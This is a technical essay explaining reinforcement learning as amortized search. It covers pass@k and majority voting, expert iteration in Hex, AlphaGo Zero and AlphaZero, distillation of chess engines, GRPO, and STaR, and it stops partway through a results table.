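# Reinforcement learning as amortized search: training a policy on what sampling and selection find

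## Sampling, selection and one-try accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Programs that play board games and language models that solve mathematics or coding problems can also give better outputs without further training if the user has them produce many candidates and keeps the best one. This usually beats asking once, but it takes more computation for every question, roughly a hundred times as much for a hundred candidates. The view of reinforcement learning as amortized search is that training mostly moves the advantage of sampling and selection into the model's weights, so that a single attempt afterwards does what many attempts plus a selection step did before.

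A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over possible moves or answers, given a board position or a question. The base model is the policy before the training whose effect we want to measure. The base model in one experiment is often the final model from another, so it need not be a raw pretrained network.

### One try, many tries and a vote

The plainest measure is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over questions. Its generous relative, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the policy gives the correct answer to some question probability p, and the samples are independent, then

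$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

Nobody knows p in practice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models, gave what became the usual estimate: draw n samples per problem, with n at least k (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that a random k of the n samples include a correct one. Putting the observed success rate into the first formula looks simpler but comes out too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists what the estimate takes for granted: the n samples are independent draws for the same prompt, and n is reasonably large relative to k.

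The third measure is maj@k, the accuracy of the most frequent final answer among k samples. A small example shows how much the three measures can differ. Suppose a policy faces two questions. On question A, it gives the correct answer probability 0.40 and two wrong answers 0.35 and 0.25. On question B, it gives the correct answer probability 0.30 and two wrong answers 0.50 and 0.20.

| Measure | Question A | Question B | Average |
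|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| pass@8 | 98.3% | 94.2% | about 96% |
| maj@3 | 42.2% | 27.6% | 34.9% |
| maj@100 | about 71% | about 1% | about 36% |
| majority vote, unlimited samples | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The vote breaks ties at random. With unlimited samples, it always returns the policy's most probable answer, which is right on A and wrong on B. It converges slowly on A because the correct answer leads its nearest rival by only five points. A vote over three samples is slightly less accurate on average than a single try. If the most probable answer were wrong on both questions, as it is on B, unlimited voting would score zero.

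Voting usually works better than that on real question sets. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting for language models that write out their reasoning, which they called self-consistency. They prompted a model with worked examples, sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% comes from greedy decoding, where the model takes the most probable next token at each step, so it is similar to pass@1 but not identical.

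The method relies on correct chains tending to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do, even when their steps differ. When this fails, voting helps little. UL2-20B, the smallest model that Wang and colleagues tried, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K and stayed at 0.0% on a task of joining the last letters of words. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the whole chain, corrected for length, gave 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as the plain count. The probabilities of individual chains were so similar that using them added almost nothing to counting how many chains agreed. The method needs answers that one can compare and count, which rules out essays and, without further work, most programs.

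A correct answer needs only a plurality to win the vote. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, give the case of a correct answer with probability 0.35 whose strongest rival has 0.10. The correct answer wins nearly every large vote, although a single try usually fails. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point with a probability of 0.30 and scattered errors, but it also lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of voting, which is too strong. On question B, each additional vote makes failure more certain, so whether a benchmark score rises with k depends on its mix of questions like A and B.

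### The selector

Both pass@k and maj@k describe sampling followed by a choice, and they differ only in the selector, the rule that picks among the candidates. The selector may be a majority vote, a tree search that looks ahead through possible continuations, the model's own likelihood, or a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct. Examples of verifiers are answer keys, test suites and proof checkers.

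Chen and colleagues showed how much the choice of selector matters. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with one sample each. When they drew 100 samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they instead kept one that passed the unit tests, it solved 77.5%. The policy and the number of samples were the same in both cases, but selecting with unit tests gained almost six times as much over a single sample. The 77.5% is pass@100, because the same tests selected and graded the programs. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as best-of-k with an oracle selector. A programmer with a less complete test suite would solve fewer problems this way.

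In the same experiments, choosing the program with the highest total log-probability, instead of the highest average per token, was sometimes slightly worse than choosing one at random.

### Where "amortized" comes from

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. The computational use of the word developed in statistics, where inferring hidden causes from observations is slow if a program starts afresh each time. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, proposed doing some of the computation in advance by training a model on the results of past inferences, then using it to answer new queries quickly. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) describes a version with neural networks, in which optimizing the weights takes time but the trained network can then handle a new observation in a single pass.

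Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, reports a network that produced solutions to a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. He counts reinforcement learning policies as examples of amortization, because a trained policy predicts the best action instead of solving an optimization problem at every moment to find it. He calls a model "fully amortized" if it doesn't use the objective after training. By this definition, a language model that answers once without a verifier is fully amortized.

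In the newer work, as in the older, reusing earlier inferences saves computation but also carries their errors into later answers. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked people to guess which officers in an imaginary army had defected. When a simple query came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the first predicted their answers to the second (a correlation of 0.28, modest but significant). The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed.

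The other feature is that generating the sampler's training data already requires a fairly good sampler, a problem Stuhlmüller and colleagues acknowledge. One of their remedies is to train on the approximate results so far, use the improved model on the next problem, and then train again.

### Sample, select, distil, repeat

That alternation is common to the methods that the amortized-search view tries to explain. Each method samples answers from the policy, uses a selector to turn the samples into a better distribution (the target), trains the policy towards the target, and repeats the procedure with the new policy. The training step is distillation, which teaches a policy to produce directly what a slower procedure or another model produces. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the loop expert iteration and used tree search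 as the selector for the board game Hex.

Ousherovitch and Tewari formalize the middle step, selection, as an operator that takes the policy and a sample budget and returns a new distribution over answers. With a verifier and N samples, the probability of the correct answer goes from p to 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a vote, the new probability also depends on the probabilities of the competing answers.

Distillation then closes the gap between the target q and the policy π. The usual measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

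$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} .$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the target and its probability under the policy, taken over answers drawn from the target. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the policy gives little probability to answers that are likely under the target. Given samples from the target, minimising the divergence amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the selected answers.

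If the selector is a majority vote with unlimited samples, the target puts all its probability on the first-ranked answer to each of the two questions. If distillation then works perfectly, the trained policy is always right on A and always wrong on B, so its pass@1 is 50%. Further rounds of the loop change nothing, because every vote is by then unanimous.

If a verifier selects from eight samples, the target is correct whenever at least one sample is correct. One round raises pass@1 to about 96%. The second round starts from a policy that errs on B less than 6% of the time, so the eight samples will almost never all be wrong, and pass@1 rises to almost 100%.

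The policy, questions and training step are the same in both cases, so the selector accounts for the difference between a final accuracy of 50% and one of nearly 100%. On question B, the wrong answer that wins the vote is closer to the starting policy than the correct answer is, with a KL divergence of 0.69 against 1.20, so the training step will train the policy to give the wrong answer at least as readily as the correct one.

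The selectors differ in where their information comes from. A vote reflects a preference that the policy already has, while a verifier adds a fact about the question. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study selection by the model's own confidence and call the result sharpening. They note that this kind of self-training cannot create information that the model lacks and can only make existing knowledge reachable with less computation. They too describe fine-tuning on best-of-N samples as a way of amortizing the search.

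Perfect distillation is an idealization, because a network may imitate its target badly. Anthony and colleagues observe that the target's lead over the current policy limits how much one round can gain, and that the quality of imitation determines how close the new policy comes to that limit. A network also shares its weights across questions, so training on question A can improve or worsen its answers to question B, whereas the arithmetic above treats each question separately. This sharing is the reason to amortize, since the goal is to do well on questions for which no one ran the search. According to Amos, fully amortized models tend to do best when the solutions follow a predictable pattern and the range of problems is not too wide.

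### Policy gradients and GRPO

Most current reinforcement learning on language models never writes down a target. Policy-gradient methods sample an answer, score it, and shift the weights so that the answer becomes more probable if it scored above some baseline and less probable if it scored below. An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops this second network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, gives each a reward r, and computes an advantage from the group's own statistics:

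$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

Every token in answer i gets this advantage. Clipping limits the size of each update, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, which is initially the model that training started from.

Suppose three of the group's eight answers to question A are correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. If only two of eight answers to B are correct, those two get +1.73, so correct answers get more weight when they are rarer. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no signal about the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that, because GRPO scores each answer only relative to the others in its group, its users often draw far more samples per prompt than was usual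 with earlier methods. DeepSeekMath used 64.

DeepSeekMath took its rewards from a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier assigns rewards of 1 or 0 instead, as in the setup that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.

*DeepSeekMath* writes several training methods as one gradient formula in which only the source of the samples and the weight on each sample vary, which makes it easier to see that this is the same loop. Fine-tuning on filtered answers gives correct samples weight one and wrong samples weight zero. GRPO gives wrong samples negative weight, so it also learns from what the selector rejects. In DeepSeek's comparison on a small model, GRPO did better than filtering. Filtering fresh samples from the current policy also did better than filtering a fixed batch from the initial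 one, with the gap opening late in training. This is some evidence that repeating the loop helps.

There is also an implied target. Maximising reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model has an exact solution, which Huang and colleagues write out for their own reward and which has the same form for any other:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

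The optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward. On question B with a verifier, β = 1 raises the probability of the correct answer from 30% to about 54%, and β = 0.25 raises it to about 96%. Real training runs only approximate this optimum. Under the formula, an answer with base probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

### Three claims about the endpoint

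People who describe reinforcement learning as amortized search may have any of three claims in mind, and these are easy to run together.

1. The transfer claim: training only moves the results of search into the policy. One-try accuracy rises, while the set of questions that the model can solve in many tries stays about the same.
2. The majority-vote ceiling: one-try accuracy after training ends at the base model's majority-vote accuracy.
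3. The sampling bound: training cannot take the policy beyond what the base model can sample at all.

The two-question example shows that these claims differ. A policy that perfectly distills the vote ends exactly at the majority-vote ceiling and stays within the sampling bound, but it fits the transfer claim only in part. Its one-try accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, while its pass@8 falls from about 96% to 50% because it can no longer solve B in any number of tries. A policy that perfectly distills a verifier's picks exceeds the majority-vote ceiling, reaching nearly 100% when the base model's vote scores 50%, but it produces no answer that the base model could not have sampled. The majority-vote ceiling therefore cannot be a general law, though it might still hold when the vote is the only selector, or describe what verifier-based training achieves in practice.

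*DeepSeekMath* offers early evidence for the transfer claim. On GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's maj@K but not its pass@K. DeepSeek interpreted this as training making correct answers already among the model's likely outputs more probable, without adding to its fundamental abilities. But this was only one model, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that training only on questions from the earlier instruction tuning, with plain sampling, may explain why only maj@K improved.

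The rise in maj@K does not by itself show that the majority-vote ceiling rose. Training may have changed which answer is most probable on some questions, which distilling an unlimited vote never does. But wider margins alone could also explain the rise. If the probability of the correct answer to question A increases from 0.40 to 0.60, a vote of 100 samples goes from succeeding seven times in ten to succeeding almost every time, although the winner of an unlimited vote stays the same.

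There can also be a trade-off between one-try and many-try accuracy. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on MATH. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 15.8% at pass@1 and 59.8% at pass@64, while fine-tuning with an objective built for 64 tries gave 13.5% and 67.6%. The loss at one try is within the noise, with standard errors of about 1.5 points, but the gain at 64 tries is more solid. A method that optimizes only one-try accuracy may therefore lose some of the variety that search depends on.

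The sampling bound looks like the safest of the three, but taken literally it is also the least informative, because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability. In practice, the limit depends on how many samples are drawn. If the correct answer has probability 1 in 10,000, eight samples have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it, and an even chance takes about 6,900 samples. The limit can also shift over repeated rounds of training, because after the first round the samples come from the trained policy, which may find in eight tries what the base model would have needed thousands to find.

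## Expert iteration in Hex, Go and chess

Board games suit the loop of sampling, selecting and distilling unusually well. The rules determine who has won, and a program can try as many continuations as time allows. Researchers can also rate a network on the same scale whether it plays its first choice or uses search. The selector in these games is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Researchers later applied the loop to written reasoning with an answer key, and tree search to text, but the games have the clearest measurements.

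### Monte Carlo tree search

Anthony and colleagues used Hex on a 9 × 9 board of hexagonal cells. The players take turns placing stones. Black tries to link the top edge to the bottom, and White tries to link the left edge to the right. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws.

MCTS grows a tree in which the nodes are positions and the branches are moves. For each position s, the program keeps a count n(s) of the simulations that have passed through it. For each move a from that position, it keeps a count n(s,a) and the total reward r(s,a) of the simulations that used the move (say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss). One simulation goes like this:

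1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score, where the score is

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)}+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}} .$$

2. Expansion: when a move leads to a position outside the tree, the program adds that position.
3. Rollout: from there it plays on with some fast rule until the game ends. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues simply used random moves.
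4. Backup: it adds the result to the totals of every move along the path and raises their counts by one.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. Anthony and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per move.

The first term of the score is the move's average result so far, and the second is large for moves with few visits. Suppose 1,000 simulations have passed through a position and c is 0.25, the value in the Hex experiments. Move A has won 330 of its 600 simulations, so its score is 0.55 + 0.03 = 0.58. Move B has won 9 of 20, but its score is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the next simulation tries B. If B then loses, its score drops to about 0.57 and the search goes back to A. If B wins, the search stays with it for a while. The search therefore gives most of its visits to moves that keep doing well as it examines them further, but it still tries every move.

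As a source of information, tree search in a board game is closer to a verifier than to a majority vote, although its final choice looks a bit like a vote among 10,000 simulations. The rules of the game decide the result of each rollout, and those results steer later simulations. If a move to which the policy assigns high probability keeps losing games, the search will visit it less often.

### The expert iteration algorithm

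Anthony and colleagues call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. In each iteration, the current apprentice plays against itself to produce positions. The expert searches from each position and records a target for the network. A new apprentice trains on the pairs of positions and targets, then becomes part of the search, which gives a stronger expert for the next iteration.

Using the apprentice to produce the positions is much faster than playing whole games with search, and the positions resemble those the network will reach when it plays by itself. Anthony and colleagues took only one position from each game in their imitation experiments, because neighbouring positions are too similar to add much.

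In the basic algorithm, training restarts at each iteration on new data only. An online version keeps the earlier data, so it needs fewer expert moves per iteration and can improve the expert more often.

The search finds good moves one position at a time, and the network generalises them to unsearched positions. In an ordinary policy-gradient method, the network has to do both, since it finds good moves only when it happens to play them.

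### Chosen-move and visit-count targets

There are two natural things to copy from a search. The first is the move it chose, a*, the one with the most visits. The loss at position s is then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{chosen}}=-\log \pi(a^*\mid s),$$

which is small when the network gives the chosen move a high probability. The second is the whole distribution of visits:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{visits}}=-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

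The two losses differ most when the search found two moves about equally good. Suppose it gave 5,200 visits to A and 4,800 to B, while the network puts 10% on A and 90% on B. The chosen-move loss is high, at 2.3, but the visit-count loss is only 0.56 above its minimum. If the visits had been 9,900 to 100, the visit-count loss for the same network would have been about 2.2 above its minimum. The visit-count loss therefore penalises a mistake roughly in proportion to how strongly the search favoured one move over the other. Visit counts also give the network information about the moves that the expert rejected, which it needs to guide later searches.

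Anthony and colleagues used the same 100,000 search moves to train two networks, one on the moves the search chose and the other on its visit counts. The networks were almost equally good at predicting the search's choice, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-count network. Yet the visit-count network was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger in play, presumably because its errors were less harmful. A lead of 50 Elo points means winning about 57% of games, and a lead of 200 points about 75%.

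Training on three more batches of 100,000 moves, on positions from the network's own play, added another 120 Elo. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned to copy, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even match with so few games. The network picked moves without looking ahead, yet it had caught up with a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. An earlier attempt on Atari games copied only the expert's chosen moves and fell well short of the expert, despite using 800,000 of them.

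This is a very complete example of amortized search, but the search itself was weak because it used no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules and evaluated positions by random play.

### Putting the network back into the search

To build a stronger expert, Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to the selection score:

$$w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{n(s,a)+1},\qquad w=100,$$

where π̂ is the apprentice's probability for the move. If the apprentice gives a move 40%, the bonus is 40 before the first visit, which swamps any average result between 0 and 1. After 100 visits it has fallen to about 0.4, and after 1,000 to about 0.04. The network thus decides where the search looks first, and the results of the simulations decide where it ends up.

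With this bonus, the search won 97% of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Evaluating the network made each search about twice as slow, so a fairer comparison would give plain search twice as many simulations. But plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against plain search with the original number. In Elo terms, a 97% win rate is a lead of about 600 points, and 56% is a lead of about 42. If every doubling added 42 points, plain search would need about 14 doublings, or about 16,000 times as many simulations, to make up the difference. The gain per doubling surely changes over such a range, so this is only a rough indication of how much the network helped.

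### What limits progress in each round

The Hex results show how a round's gain is limited by both the expert's lead over the apprentice and the quality of the imitation. After the imitation experiments, the apprentice network was about as strong as plain search, so it could gain little from copying plain search further. Guiding the search with the network then restored the expert's lead. The guided search beat plain search 97% of the time, so it was probably much stronger than the apprentice too. Without this guidance, the online version of the algorithm reduces to an older imitation method called DAgger, in which the expert never improves and its original strength remains the target.

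A longer search gives a stronger expert, but expert iteration already spends most of its time searching for moves, so longer searches leave time for fewer training examples. A stronger expert also doesn't help much if the network is too small to represent what the search found.

Anthony and colleagues compared the loop with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that the makers of the original AlphaGo had used to train their network. Both methods used the same architecture and started from the same imitation-trained network. Over five training runs, expert iteration learned faster and reached stronger policies, with little variation between them. The online version of expert iteration did substantially better than the version that started over with each batch, and keeping all the old data was perhaps slightly better than keeping only the latest 243,000 moves.

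One reason they give for the stability is that a search considers several replies to each move, so its plans don't overfit to the current opponent. The comparison measures time in network evaluations, which leaves out the random rollouts that the search also needs, so I expect the advantage in real computing time to be somewhat smaller.

The last addition was a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position and so reduces the need for long rollouts. Training one without severe overfitting takes more than 100,000 independent games, too many for the slow expert to play, so Anthony and colleagues used games between copies of the apprentice. The value estimates made the expert much stronger, and the apprentice soon improved too. Late in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat the search-based experts from earlier in the same run.

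The final search-based program also beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with a hand-built theorem prover for discarding bad moves. It won 75.3% of games when both had 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000. It won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, more than six times as long as the trained program took. A later version, MoHex 2.0, is about 250 Elo stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, and Anthony and colleagues don't claim to have surpassed MoHex 2.0.

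### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same algorithm for Go, using roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its single network outputs a probability p for every move and a value v that predicts who will win. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it with v instead of playing out the game in a rollout.

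At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move that maximises

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

Here Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is its visit count. As in Hex, the network's preference dominates early and the search's own findings dominate later. The search then returns probabilities based on the visits,

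$$\pi_a=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where the temperature τ controls how sharply they favour the most visited move. With τ = 1, they are simply the shares of visits. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top move.

The program plays both sides of a game with these searches, and the rules then give the winner z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. The network trains on the loss

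$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term trains the value estimate on real game results, the middle term is the visit-count loss from Hex, and the last term discourages large weights. Anthony and colleagues had to train their value network on the apprentice's games, whereas DeepMind had enough compute to play full games between search-based players.

Training started from random weights. In the first run, the program played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Copying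 an expert that kept improving led to a higher level of play than copying a fixed expert, even a good one.

A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. Silver and colleagues then rated the finished program with and without its search, allowing five seconds per move:

| Player | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | no | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | yes | 3,144 |
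| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0) | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |

Without search, the network was rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. By that measure, training had put a great deal of what search finds into the weights. But the same network with search was 2,130 points stronger, a gap so large that the weaker player would almost never win.

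Only part of the 2,130-point gap reflects a failure of imitation. The tournament searches were longer than those in training, which took about 0.4 seconds each in the first run. More importantly, each improvement in the network also improves the search, so the results the network is trained to match keep getting better. If the gap closed completely, training on search results would no longer improve the network.

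The majority-vote ceiling on training does not hold here. A majority vote over unlimited samples from a network with random weights picks an arbitrary move, but after training the network played far better than that with one sample per move. The selector had information that the starting policy lacked, namely the rules and the results of games.

The sampling bound holds only in the literal sense that a random player could in principle produce any sequence of legal moves. With about 70 legal moves per turn, the chance of playing a particular 20-move sequence is about 1 in 10³⁷. Repeated rounds of search and training made such play routine, because each search started from the moves that earlier rounds had made likely.

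Exploration is also easier in board games than in text, because a program can list every legal move. The Hex search visits every move from the current position at least once, so the apprentice can't exclude any of them. In AlphaGo Zero, random noise supplies a quarter of the starting probability in each self-play search, so the search can try moves to which the network assigns almost no probability.

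### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. The loss has the same form, but z can now be 0 for a draw. AlphaGo Zero had generated its games with the best network so far, and a new network had to win more than 55% of the games in an evaluation match to replace it. AlphaZero drops this test and always uses the latest network. It does not use the symmetries of the Go board, which chess and shogi lack. In training, it runs 800 simulations per move.

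With one minute per move, AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish and 8 of 100 shogi games against Elmo, both champion programs at the time. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Each of AlphaZero's evaluations takes far more computation, so this ratio overstates the computation saved. But it does show the contribution of the amortized part, the network, which picks out the few lines worth examining.

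AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. Silver and colleagues suggest that this may be because MCTS averages value estimates over many positions, so their errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish and Elmo use, takes the best line for each side and can carry the single worst error up to the final decision. If so, search averages out errors that even a well-trained network can't easily remove in one evaluation.

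### Tree search as policy optimization

AlphaZero's selection rule began as a heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem, similar to the one behind reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Write q(a) for the search's value estimate of each move, π_θ for the network's policy and N for the number of simulations. The problem is to find the distribution y that maximises

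$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,y),\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|A|+N},$$

where |A| is the number of legal moves. The first part rewards moves with high values, and the second keeps y close to the network's policy. The exact solution is

$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha-q(a)},$$

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The divergence has its arguments the other way round from the usual penalty in language-model training, which is why the solution has a fraction in place of an exponential.

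Grill and colleagues prove that AlphaZero's rule always selects the move for which an extra visit would raise this objective fastest. Equivalently, the selected move never has a larger share of the visits than the exact solution gives it. Each simulation therefore moves the visit counts towards that solution. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, no move's final share would differ from the solution's by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N).

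The weight λ_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so more simulations weaken the pull towards the old policy. Suppose c = 1 and there are two moves. The network gives the first a probability of 70% and the search values it at 0.5, while the second has a probability of 30% and a value of 0.6. If these values don't change, the exact solution gives the better move 38% after 8 simulations, 55% after 98 and 93% after 9,998. A longer search thus has the same effect as a smaller KL penalty. On this account, distilling a tree search and optimising a penalised reward do much the same thing, except that tree search looks ahead to estimate values.

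Grill and colleagues then used the exact solution instead of the visit counts in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, the change helped a lot with 5 simulations per step and only marginally with 50. This fits the theory, because five visits spread over 18 actions give only a coarse distribution in which most actions have a count of zero, and that makes a poor training target. This was much less of a problem in Hex, where the search used 10,000 simulations.

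### How much search a network can absorb

In Go, the expert kept changing. Measuring how much of a search a network can take over requires a fixed expert and a very large number of examples. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

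They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value. It doesn't look further ahead, but with around 30 legal moves, it still runs the network around 30 times per turn.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached 2,299 Elo in a tournament among the programs, compared with 2,711 for the Stockfish setting it was trained to copy. That 412-point gap implies an expected score of about 9% for the network against Stockfish at that setting. The network fully solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. It had a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against human players online, but that rating isn't comparable with the tournament figures because it comes from a different pool of opponents.

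Memorising positions can't explain this strength, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Larger models played better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and the next doubling added about 40, though each rating is uncertain by about 15 points. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation remains out of reach and that closing the gap may depend more on better architectures or training methods than on further scale.

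Some of the shortfall probably has other causes. The network receives only the current position, while Stockfish also receives the previous moves, which matter for avoiding draws by repetition. However, the teacher did not use its time especially well. Stockfish with 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about the same total time, reached 2,935, which is 224 points above the teacher, and the teacher was 412 points above the network.

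*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes related work aimed at playing strength rather than faithful imitation of a search. In one example, a 240-million-parameter network finds the only move that draws and correctly evaluates the position as drawn. In another, it finds a long king march from a famous game by the grandmaster Nigel Short. These examples were selected, but they suggest that a network can learn some patterns that seem to require long lookahead.

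The tournament by Ruoss and colleagues also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero, each with and without search:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's value network without tree search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. A better network can therefore replace a lot of search, though the two programs also differ in architecture and in how, not just how much, they were trained. Search still added 440 points to Leela's value network, nearly as much as the 478 it added to AlphaZero's.

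In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off more systematically by training many AlphaZero-style programs on small Hex boards. At a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training computation could reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, until almost no search remained. Whether extra training reduces total computation depends on how many games the program will play, since training is done once but search is repeated at every move.

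The experiments by Grill and colleagues give indirect evidence on whether search helps more during training or during play. With 5 simulations per step, most of their improvement came from giving the network a better training target, and using the better distribution to choose actions added little. With 50 simulations, most of it came from changes inside the search. Hamrick and colleagues, in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tested the question directly by removing search from different parts of MuZero. They found it most useful during learning, where it improved both the targets and the data that the agent collected. Search during play still matters, at least in the larger games, where AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each lose at least 440 Elo points without it.

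## Learning from filtered solutions: STaR and its successors

When researchers applied expert iteration to written reasoning, they mostly replaced tree search with a cruder method. The model writes complete solutions, and a script discards those whose final answers don't match an answer key. The answer key has the same role as the rules in Hex and Go, but it provides a check only on the final answer, not on the steps leading to it.

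### STaR

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used this loop to train GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. Each round goes like this:

1. The model sees a handful of worked examples and writes one solution to each training question, using greedy decoding.
2. The script keeps the solutions that reach the known answer.
3. For each failed question, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches the answer, the script keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had not needed one.
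4. The original GPT-J, not the latest version, trains on everything kept.
5. The resulting model writes the solutions for the next round.

GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy at adding two-digit numbers digit by digit. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds its overall accuracy on numbers of one to five digits was 89.5%. A model trained on 10,000 sums without written working reached 76.3%.

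The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five choices each, and GSM8K:

| Method (all with GPT-J) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
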